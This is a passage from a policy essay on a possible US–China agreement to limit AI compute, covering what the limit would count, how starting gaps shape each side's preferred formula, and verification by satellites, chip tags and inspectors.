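If China accepted the same limit, slowing down wouldn't give it the lead. The two governments would first have to agree on what to count. Buildings are the easiest to check, but a limit on buildings would miss better chips in old data centers and training runs at small sites. A limit on chips would work better if it covered rented chips as well as owned ones, since a country could otherwise stay within the limit at home and train on rented chips abroad.

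The unequal starting point makes any formula contentious. If both countries increased their compute by 50% a year, each would have about 3.4 times as much after three years, and the United States would still have ten times as much as China. If they instead capped compute at today's American level, the United States would have to stop adding compute at once, while China could keep adding it for another two or three years. The United States would therefore prefer equal growth rates, and China an equal ceiling. A cap on the size of training runs might be easier to accept, because it would restrain the United States without making it give up the chips it uses to serve customers.

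Anthropic expects talks to go best when the United States has a large lead, because the lead gives it leverage. A large lead also gives China more reason to refuse any limit that preserves that lead. China might still want a deal that slows American developers more than its own, and the United States could more easily offer one if it could safely give up part of its lead.

Each side would also need to trust the checks. Satellites can find large sites, and tags that report a chip's location could help account for chips elsewhere. Alexander points out that such tags would also help catch smugglers, so the United States has a reason to develop them even without an agreement. The limit should end gradually to avoid an overhang.

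The United States and its allies could partly enforce China's side of the deal by withholding chips and chipmaking machines. China has no similar leverage over American developers, so it would probably ask for inspectors at sites in Texas and Tennessee. Developers would resist this, because inspectors who can tell what model a data center is training could also learn the methods used to train it.
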